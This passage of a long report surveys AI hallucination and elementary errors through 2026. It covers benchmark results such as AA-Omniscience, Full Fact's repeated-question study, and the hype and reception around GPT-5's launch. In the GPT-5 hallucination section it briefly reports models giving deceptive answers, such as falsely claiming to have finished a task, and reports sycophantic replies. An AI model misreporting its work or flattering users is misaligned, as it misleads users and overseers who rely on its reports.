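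The 16-month average covers only flaws that have since disappeared. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the flaws were still noticeable two years after publication, so the typical flaw lasts more than two years, even though those that disappear often do so quickly.

### How far the study can be trusted

Reusing the original tests makes old and new results comparable, but newer models may have seen those tests in training. The answer to the strawberry question is all over the web, so a model could output "three" without counting. Arithmetic in other bases is harder to memorize because the possible sums are endless, so newer models' success at it is better evidence that they have improved at working through a problem. A model could still have learned the answers to a particular published set. Memorization is less of a concern for invented citations, because a request for a literature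 review has no single right answer.

The choice of findings probably makes faults look shorter-lived than they are. Developers hear about widely cited failures and have good reason to fix mistakes that users joke about, while obscure failures may last longer. Striking results also tend to shrink when repeated, even on the same model, because some were partly due to luck. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should reduce the effect of luck.

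The group of models may bias the results in the other direction because it includes small models, which have less room to store facts. The trend line may therefore show more niche hallucination than the best products of late 2026 have. But a finding can expire on the trend line while the fault remains strong in a few models, and people who use those models will still encounter it.

It is less certain when the findings stopped being true than whether they still hold. The oldest of the 20 models came out in July 2024, more than a year after some of the findings. If a fault disappeared before then, for example in late 2023, results from these models could not show when.

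Because publication is slow, outdated findings keep circulating. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. Of the publications from 2026, 69% tested models at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 article that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All of its AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

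Old results can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that readers shouldn't discount evidence by a fixed amount for its age, but should ask which part of a conclusion depends on the tested model being similar to current ones. An error rate from 2023 is weak evidence about a chatbot in 2026, but a finding about how people check a chatbot's answers may hold for much longer.

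### Two forecasts with different results

The optimists of 2024 were largely right about elementary errors, and more accurate than the critics who expected such errors to last. Counting letters and adding in base 8 were standard examples of what language models couldn't do, but within about two years of o1's release neither example still held. Writing out intermediate steps is a good explanation for the improvement, because it makes problems like these easy.

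Models still make some elementary errors, and long counts are harder for them than short ones. If a model gets each step of a count right 99.9% of the time, it will get a ten-step count right 99% of the time but a 1,000-step count only 37% of the time. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan) tests this weakness by having models count repeated symbols until they fail. A model that can count the Rs in "strawberry" may therefore be unable to follow a simple rule for as long as a task requires.

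The systems that Sutskever forecast "will not get confused" had not arrived by November 2025, eleven months after his forecast. That month, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains. He offered two explanations. One, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", so that they can't do basic things. If that is right, the training that taught models to count letters may also cause some of the silly mistakes they still make.

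The expectation that reasoning would reduce invented facts failed its first serious test within seven months, when o3 gave more false answers on PersonQA than o1. Models have improved a great deal since, so the optimists were arguably early rather than wrong about the result, but their reason was mostly mistaken. The clearest gains came from abstaining and from web search, neither of which requires reasoning training. Reasoning probably makes both work better, since a model can plan its searches and compare what it finds, but it can't replace them. A model with no source to consult and little reward for abstaining may therefore still invent an answer about an obscure subject, even after a long chain of careful-looking steps.

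## What models of late 2026 do when they do not know

By late 2026 developers had made very different choices about how often their models abstain. On AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Google's most cautious Gemini 4 models give false answers to about 4% of the questions they don't get right, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives false answers to 59%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right but gives false answers to more than half of the rest.

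### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or deleted the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. The system also dropped questions that leading models found too easy.

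The models answer without web search or other tools. Their instructions say that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton, and the answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as abstaining.

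AA-Omniscience grades hedged answers more leniently than SimpleQA does. A model might answer that it doesn't know who devised a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. AA-Omniscience's grader counts this as abstaining, even though Goldman is the wrong name, while SimpleQA's would mark it wrong.

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other figures:

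index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025.

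The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not get right. GPT-5, set to high effort so that it worked longer before answering, got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, of all questions wrongly.

### From November 2025 to September 2026

When the test came out, Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, which the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The 26% figure is probably right, since Jackson and colleagues also report it and it fits the announcement's statement that GPT-5's rate was more than three times as high.

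The table shows some results on the original test, with the effort setting where Artificial Analysis named one. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Abstained or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
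| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 49% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 73% | 24% | 9% |

Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month as the test and immediately took first place with an index of 13, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. It had the highest hallucination rate in the table but still gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, because it answered more questions correctly. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* says that the model almost always makes up an answer when it doesn't have one.

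Google released its next large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in early 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard put its accuracy at 55%, only about two points above Gemini 3 Pro's. But its index was 33, which means it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, roughly half as many as Gemini 3 Pro. It can't have learned many new facts, so most of the improvement came from abstaining. GPT-5-mini had improved on SimpleQA in the same way.

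Anthropic's models were moving in the other direction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its rate rose 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, up from 64% for Fable 5.

That nine-point rise in the rate exaggerates the change between the models, because the rate's denominator contained so few questions. Fable 5.1 got 1.8 percentage points more of the questions right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 points more wrong, so the two models had the same index.

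Larger models were generally more accurate, but Jackson and colleagues found that they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, which is further evidence against Suleyman's reasoning.

### What changed in version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated one model from another. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions rather than to worse models. It also now calls the index the "net score".

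Suppose a model gets 4,000 of the original 6,000 questions right and 1,000 wrong, and abstains on 1,000. Its accuracy is 67%, its net score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the testers then delete 3,000 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls to 33% and its net score to 0, but its hallucination rate is still 50%.

Accuracy and net scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared. Hallucination rates should have changed less, but each model will also have missed some of the deleted questions, so a difference of a few points between versions means little. A fall from 88% to 4% is far too large to be due to the new questions.

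Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation too. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of its questions and keeps the rest private. If developers had trained on the published questions, their models should do better on them. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points higher on the private questions.

### The leading models in November 2026

| Model and effort setting | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Abstained or partially correct |
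|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | at most 77% | 59% | at least 13% | at least 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 45% to 66% | about 4% | 1% to 2% | 33% to 53% |

Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered 12% wrongly, or about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, though rounding could move that 57% by about six points either way. Its accuracy is a substantial gain over Fable 5.1, which scored 67% on the older, easier set. A few of the answers counted as Fable 5.2's came from other Claude models, because Anthropic's system reroutes requests that its safety filters flag.

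Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra below only Fable 5.2 for accuracy. Fable 5.2 scored 77% at its high setting, so Astra scored at most that, and at least 13% of Astra's answers were wrong. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a similar rate, 55% at max effort.

Carbon answered between 45% and about 66% of the questions correctly. The lower limit comes from Voss, who describes Carbon as having the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models that got at least 45% right. The upper limit comes from the net scores, since no model except Fable 5.2 scored above 64. Anywhere in that range, Carbon answered only 1% to 2% of all questions falsely, so Voss's summary that it "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" overstates how often it did so on this test.

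Carbon's hallucination rate depends heavily on its effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon ranked first overall at its high setting, but its 4% hallucination rate was measured at medium. The high setting is not among the three lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, and the third lowest is 8%, so its rate must be at least about twice that of the medium setting. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, presents Carbon as narrowly beating Claude Opus 5.5 and as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, and a reader could easily assume that both results come from the same setting.

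One possible reason is that a model that works for longer finds more candidate answers and is then more likely to offer one. But longer work doesn't always have that effect. Gemini 4 Argon, released a month before Carbon, had a rate of about 4% at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's large overall improvement on Gemini 3.1 Pro partly to lower hallucination. When Artificial Analysis tested Argon and Carbon, Google had opened them only to selected users, so few people had yet been able to use such a cautious Gemini model.

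The model with the third-lowest rate, LFM3-1.7B, is tiny by comparison. On the earlier version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded in autumn 2026 was 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A small model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. It is much harder to keep the rate at 4% while correctly answering about half or more of a set of expert questions, as Carbon did.

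A year earlier, the cautious choice was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got 16% of questions right and 22% wrong. Carbon at medium effort was right at least 19 times as often as it was wrong.

### What a low rate costs

Carbon at medium effort leaves between a third and a little over half of the questions without a complete answer, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2. Someone who switched from Carbon to Fable would get between 13 and 34 more right answers per 100 questions, and about 10 more wrong ones.

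Carbon may give fewer right answers than Fable partly because it knows less, and not only because it is more cautious. If about one in ten of the guesses Carbon withholds would have been right, as with GPT-5-mini, it loses roughly 3 to 5 right answers per 100 questions through caution and avoids 30 to 48 wrong ones.

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, Fable scores higher than Carbon. Carbon overtakes it once a wrong answer loses between 1.2 and 3.5 times as many points as a right answer earns, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. With the nine-point penalty that the SimpleQA paper proposed, Carbon would score between 24 and 53 out of 100, and Fable would score −29. The tests differ, but Carbon's score is much higher than those of four leading models in February 2026, which fell below zero on SimpleQA even with a three-point penalty.

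Abstaining is also less of a drawback when the model can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit systems with search, because the model can search when it can't answer a question. It still needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. The launch announcement gives the example of a question about "MCP", the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for something irrelevant.

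Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing, because a general ranking penalizes it, as Kalai and colleagues had urged. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. If OpenAI cut Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to 4%, the model would gain 2.75 points. Its accuracy would have to fall by more than 27 percentage points to cancel that gain.

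However, users notice every refusal but may never notice a plausible wrong date. OpenAI may have judged that its customers prefer an answer to a refusal, as Altman said in 2023 of ChatGPT's users. It may also expect most customers to have web search switched on, which would make the model's behavior from memory less important.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested questions closer to ordinary use and published its first results in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of these questions were simple and factual, while others concerned disputed civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

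They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Factuality covers hallucination and whether an answer represents the evidence correctly. Transparency includes admitting uncertainty, and civic responsibility includes balance on democratic questions.

The models answered many questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive topics. Most of the recurring faults did not involve invented information. Chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. For example, many patients in England pay prescription charges, while patients in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland do not. An answer that gave the English rule without saying so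 would mislead a reader in Cardiff, even if it came from a real source.

Abstention does little to prevent these faults. A model that learned last year's benefit rate has a definite answer and nothing to lower its confidence, so training it to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low would not correct the error. Checking the date of the information would help more.

Full Fact also found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A test that asks each question once can't detect this, and a person who asks once can't tell that the chatbot would have answered differently the next day. The changes may come from uncertainty in the model, or from updates to the product or the web pages it found.

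The study's twenty-two questions about British public life are too few to give a general error rate, and Full Fact chose some of them because their subjects attract misinformation. The careful marking makes the study more useful for showing which mistakes persist. The main problems it found are milder than those in the broadcasters' study of mid-2025, but the two studies used different questions and standards, so comparing them can't show how much chatbots improved between them.

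### What "solved" could mean

By autumn 2026, Google had come close to a solution, if that means a capable model that rarely states a falsehood from memory when it is free to abstain. Carbon and Argon are large commercial models, which answers a doubt left by the earlier training experiments, since most of those used small models. Habib's claim that the problem was solvable looks much stronger on this evidence than it did when his one-year deadline passed, although AA-Omniscience covers only short answers. In the long, sourced answers that *HalluHard* tested, models could make errors in many more places.

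The results are less clear for the 20% threshold that Marcus attributed to Suleyman, because they can depend on whether the 20% is a share of all questions, of answers given, or of questions the model didn't get right. Carbon at medium effort passes on all three measures. Fable 5.2 passes on the first two but fails badly on the third. Astra also fails on the third, and whether it passes on the first two depends on its exact accuracy. All of these results came almost a year after the end of 2025.

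A stricter reading would require that people can accept a factual answer from any leading chatbot without checking it. In November 2026 they could not. On AA-Omniscience's difficult questions, excluding partially correct replies, between one in 50 and one in 20 of Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with about one in eight of Fable 5.2's and at least one in seven of Astra's. The models made these errors even though all had been instructed that it was better to admit ignorance.

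## GPT-5: what was expected and what arrived

Many people expected GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, to fix almost every problem with language models, including invented facts and elementary errors. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Within weeks, users had pushed OpenAI to bring back an older model, and newspapers were asking whether progress in AI had stalled. GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4, but it looked like a small improvement on the models released in the previous few months.

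### What OpenAI said and what others heard

The most extreme expectation for GPT-5 came from outside OpenAI. On 27 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, Chen (2023), who ran a financial software startup, posted that he had "been told" that OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 that December and expected the model to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Chen then posted a correction, saying that this was not a consensus belief at OpenAI but that "non zero people there" held it. The first post got about 2,700 likes and the correction got 136.

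Chen's test for AGI was also odd. He expected people to hotly debate whether GPT-5 qualified, "which means it will". GPT-4 might already have passed that test, since one person replied that a fifth of the world would call it AGI if they saw it.

Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* included the correction, but its headline credited the claim to an "expert". Bourne (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI in hot seat over GPT-4 successor ambitions* that OpenAI's leaders said they had not started training GPT-5. The company was unlikely to finish a model by December that it had not begun in March. GPT-5 came out 20 months after the rumoured date, and Albergotti (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* that Altman said at the launch that it was not AGI.

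Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke more carefully at Dartmouth's engineering school in June 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* quotes her comparing GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and predicting "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within "a year and a half, let's say", or by about December 2025. The school's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), also includes the words "for specific tasks" and doesn't mention GPT-5.

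Digital Trends nevertheless presented her remark as describing the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It also reprinted a post on X that summarized her as saying the "next gen" would be "PhD-level", without mentioning specific tasks.

Murati's actual forecast came true early. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that, four months before the date she gave, the most powerful version of GPT-5 scored 88.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. GPQA doesn't test the years of original research that a doctorate also involves, but her forecast covered only some tasks.

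Altman's statements about GPT-5 grew bolder between 2024 and February 2025. At a festival in Aspen in 2024, he said he expected "a significant leap forward" but added "We don't know yet", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"*. In February 2025 he told an audience in Berlin, "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5", as Windows Central's *Sam Altman doubts he'll be smarter than GPT-5* reports. According to Tangermann's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*, he also promised that month that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be "similar" to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Tangermann quotes only that one word, so it is unclear what kind of similarity Altman meant.

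On 12 February, however, Altman published a product plan that gave a much more accurate picture of GPT-5. He described it as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had already announced o3, its second generation of reasoning model, in December 2024. Careful readers of the plan could have inferred that much of GPT-5 would be familiar by the time it arrived.

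Few people seem to have taken it that way, and Altman didn't encourage them to. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars, which 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal* took as a hint that "something big" was coming. Marcus, in *GPT-5*, counted almost six million views. The picture raised expectations, though it contained no prediction that could be scored.

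### The launch

Altman told journalists that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?*). On the livestream he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4o to a college student. Only fourteen months earlier, Murati had compared GPT-3 to a toddler, so these school grades were not measurements. Altman also claimed expertise in "any topic", where Murati had referred only to "specific tasks". This change mattered more, because a silly mistake on any subject could undermine his claim, while a few good results would have been enough to support hers.

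Users found silly mistakes within hours. Tangermann reports that they caught GPT-5 miscounting the Rs in "raspberry". The presentation also had errors, including charts that made the model look better than it was. Altman called them a "mega chart screwup" and blamed tired staff who had been working late, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*.

Part of the trouble was that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was several models. A fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled hard ones, and a program called a router chose between them. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model. According to Fortune (2025), many people had assumed GPT-5 was a single new model, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them.

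Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, explained the result in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted two days after the launch. He said that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question would sometimes get the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the system might switch between them within one conversation. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 came first in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, but at its lowest it ranked below GPT-4.1, a model from April. The router may also explain some of the miscounted letters. A question about "raspberry" is short and looks easy, so the router would probably send it to the fast model, which doesn't write out its steps.

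OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, o3 and several other models from ChatGPT on launch day. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested. Marcus mentions a petition with 3,000 signatures, which is tiny beside ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, but Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a much wider reaction. It compares the reaction to a mock funeral for retired Claude models held in San Francisco less than two weeks earlier, where one mourner said, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet".

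OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

The protest was mostly about personality. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. The share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to draw out flattery. The company acknowledged that such changes can make users less satisfied. So some people who called GPT-5 worse were objecting to a change that OpenAI considered an improvement.

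Reviewers of GPT-5's abilities mostly found it good but unsurprising. Computer scientist John Licato told Krietzberg in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, "This is GPT-4.2." Simon Willison wrote that it was not a dramatic departure from earlier models but "rarely screws up". Kieran Klassen, a developer, thought it was very good but seemed like something from a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found that one of their benchmarks cost $30 to run with GPT-5 and $400 with Claude Opus 4.1, although Claude was more accurate.

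CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that GPT-5 led most rankings by only a few percentage points and improved modestly on o3 and GPT-4.5. It also noted, as most reviewers did not, that GPT-5's router now gave reasoning models to everyone, including free users. According to Altman, only a small percentage of paying users had been using them on any given day. Many ordinary users were therefore about to see a reasoning model for the first time, even though reviewers who had used o3 for months saw only a small improvement.

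### The bet on the best model

Marcus reports that the odds of OpenAI having the best AI model at the end of August dropped from 75% to 14% in an hour that day on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The bet defined "best" narrowly, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that traders thought GPT-5 was a failure.

Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* gives the rules of the bet, which had a total volume of $7.5 million. The winner would be the company with the highest score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for which of two answers they prefer without knowing which models wrote them. The bet used scores without the Arena's optional correction for "style", which adjusts for voters' tendency to favor long answers with plenty of formatting.

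CSET reported that GPT-5 took first place on the Arena in every category. But in the uncorrected ranking shortly after the launch, GPT-5 had 1,462 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,471. On the Arena's scale, a nine-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 51% of the time. Few users would notice a difference that small, but a bet on which model ranks first pays the same whatever the margin.

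Google won, as Accrue shows. The traders who had put OpenAI at 75% had expected too much from GPT-5, though a 75% forecast should be wrong a quarter of the time. The drop in OpenAI's odds is good evidence that OpenAI had no clear lead over Google. It is very little evidence of how far GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, since the traders weren't betting on that.

### Fewer factual errors, mostly with search

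OpenAI's written claim about hallucination was more modest than "PhD level expert". The company said GPT-5 was "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than its earlier models, and its own tests support that.

The main test used anonymized prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT, with web search switched on. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. With reasoning, they were about 80% less likely than o3's. Both figures are relative. For example, if 20 of every 100 answers from the older models had contained an error, the number for GPT-5 would have been 11 without reasoning and 4 with it. ChatGPT users would get a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, depending on the router.

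The 80% figure is also relative to o3, which had hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA. Some of GPT-5's gain therefore made up for a bad result four months before, and a comparison with o1 would probably have shown a smaller reduction.

On two tests of long, factual answers, OpenAI found about one-sixth as many hallucinations from GPT-5 with reasoning as from o3. On the missing-image test described earlier, GPT-5 answered anyway only 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for o3. This is one of the more impressive results, because web search can't have helped. In a large sample of typical ChatGPT conversations, deceptive answers, such as false claims to have finished a task, fell from 4.8% to 2.1% of the total.

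GPT-5 did much worse when it had to answer from memory. Without search, it gave wrong answers to about 44% of SimpleQA's questions and about half of those on AA-Omniscience. Both tests are deliberately difficult, but an expert who answered half of the hard questions in their field wrongly, instead of admitting ignorance, would soon lose people's trust.

GPT-5 was a real improvement for people asking everyday questions with search on, and probably the largest OpenAI had made in a single release. It didn't come close to ending hallucination, and OpenAI didn't claim that it had.

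### How long a task GPT-5 could finish

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures them in a way that allows comparisons across many years. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is about how long a person would need, not how long the model worked.

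Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* compares METR's estimates for successive models. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Increase over the model above | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 33-fold in 34 months | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold in 29 months | 6.1 months |

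Obsolete calls the second increase a relative slowdown because it was 27-fold and the first was 33-fold. But the second also took five months less, and growth per month was slightly faster. If GPT-4's five-minute horizon had followed METR's long-term trend of doubling about every seven months, GPT-5's would have been just under an hour and a half.

GPT-5 was therefore ahead of the trend, if the estimates are right. METR (2025) wrote that summer that such abilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". But the estimates are rough. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released a few months later, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. If the range for GPT-5 was similarly wide, its lead over the trend could be noise.

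By this measure, Altman's promise of a "similar" leap was close to correct. This counts against treating the promise as the clearest example of hype, but the result applies only to the kind of tasks METR uses, which programs can check automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that models do substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole. For example, code can pass every test and still need a lot of repair before anyone would want to use it.

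### Many small steps

The table also helps explain why GPT-5 felt like a small step. METR had put o3's horizon at about an hour and a half, so by this measure GPT-5 was only about 1.5 times better than a model OpenAI's customers had been using since April. Someone moving straight from GPT-4 would have gotten the whole 27-fold increase at once.

Obsolete argues that in 2023 people compared GPT-4 with models built on much older technology, because OpenAI had few competitors and rarely released new models. It adds that by 2025 several companies were releasing improved models almost every month, and people compared GPT-5 with the newest of those. Zvi similarly argues in *GPT-5*, a post in his AI newsletter, that the most visible gains had already come with GPT-4o, o1 and o3. He quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the improvement between April 2024 and April 2025 alone was bigger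 than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Older benchmarks had also made GPT-5's advance look smaller than GPT-4's. A New Scientist article reported that on many tests, GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which tests, the writer mentioned two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

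But a model that starts at 86% can gain at most 14 points. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4, so the second leap was larger if measured by the proportional drop in failures rather than points gained.

Harder tests left more room for the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to show. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, Obsolete gives 2.8% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 with its own setup.

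The argument about frequent releases is a convincing defence of the pace of progress but a weaker defence of the expectations. People who paid for ChatGPT in August 2025 already had o3, so a promise about GPT-4 gave them little idea of how much their own service would improve. OpenAI also chose the name, and Evans (2025) thought the backlash was partly due to calling the model 5 instead of something like 4.6. A commentator quoted by Zvi thought that o3 should have been called GPT-5. If OpenAI had done that, the same models in the same order would probably have disappointed far fewer people.

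Even Marcus, a leading sceptic, had expected OpenAI to save the name GPT-5 "for something truly remarkable", and he called this the prediction he had gotten most deeply wrong.

Altman gave a practical reason for the modest improvement. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he said OpenAI could have built "another giant model" but lacked the chips to run one for everyone who wanted it. The company therefore aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run. This explanation is convenient because it makes a limit on ability sound like a choice, though Kapoor's bill of $30 against $400 is consistent with it.

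### Whether progress had stalled

Some people took the launch as evidence about AI progress in general. The New Yorker published an article titled "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times published one on whether AI was hitting a wall. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that the leading models were clustering around similar scores.

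The consultant Said Kaymakci argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025) that the return of the older models exposed "a plateau in technical development". But people wanted GPT-4o back mainly for its manner, so its return doesn't show that technical progress had stalled. Sacks's observation was accurate, but competing models can also be close in performance when all of them are improving quickly.

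Obsolete raised the concern that the belief in a stall was already affecting policy, and wrote that Sacks's post came shortly before President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The decision actually came first. According to CSET, the administration reversed its ban on those sales in July, before GPT-5 came out, and in August announced terms that gave the government 15% of the revenue. Zvi argues, more plausibly, that officials had already decided to allow chip sales abroad and found GPT-5 a useful talking point.

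Marcus argued that progress should stall because neural networks can't reliably apply what they have learned to cases unlike their training data. He said this was why GPT-5 still made illegal moves in chess and misread pictures. He cited a new study from Arizona State University that called step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside familiar cases. If he was right, the failures were "principled", and building larger models of the same kind would not remove them. As further evidence, he noted that GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything a model has practised.

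Results over the next fifteen months were evidence against a stall. METR's next estimate for an OpenAI model was on trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, which made its estimates for the newest models more precise. By late February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about fourteen and a half hours. The change in tasks makes an exact comparison with GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes unreliable, but it can't plausibly account for a sixfold rise. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the test that Marcus had chosen. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the score.

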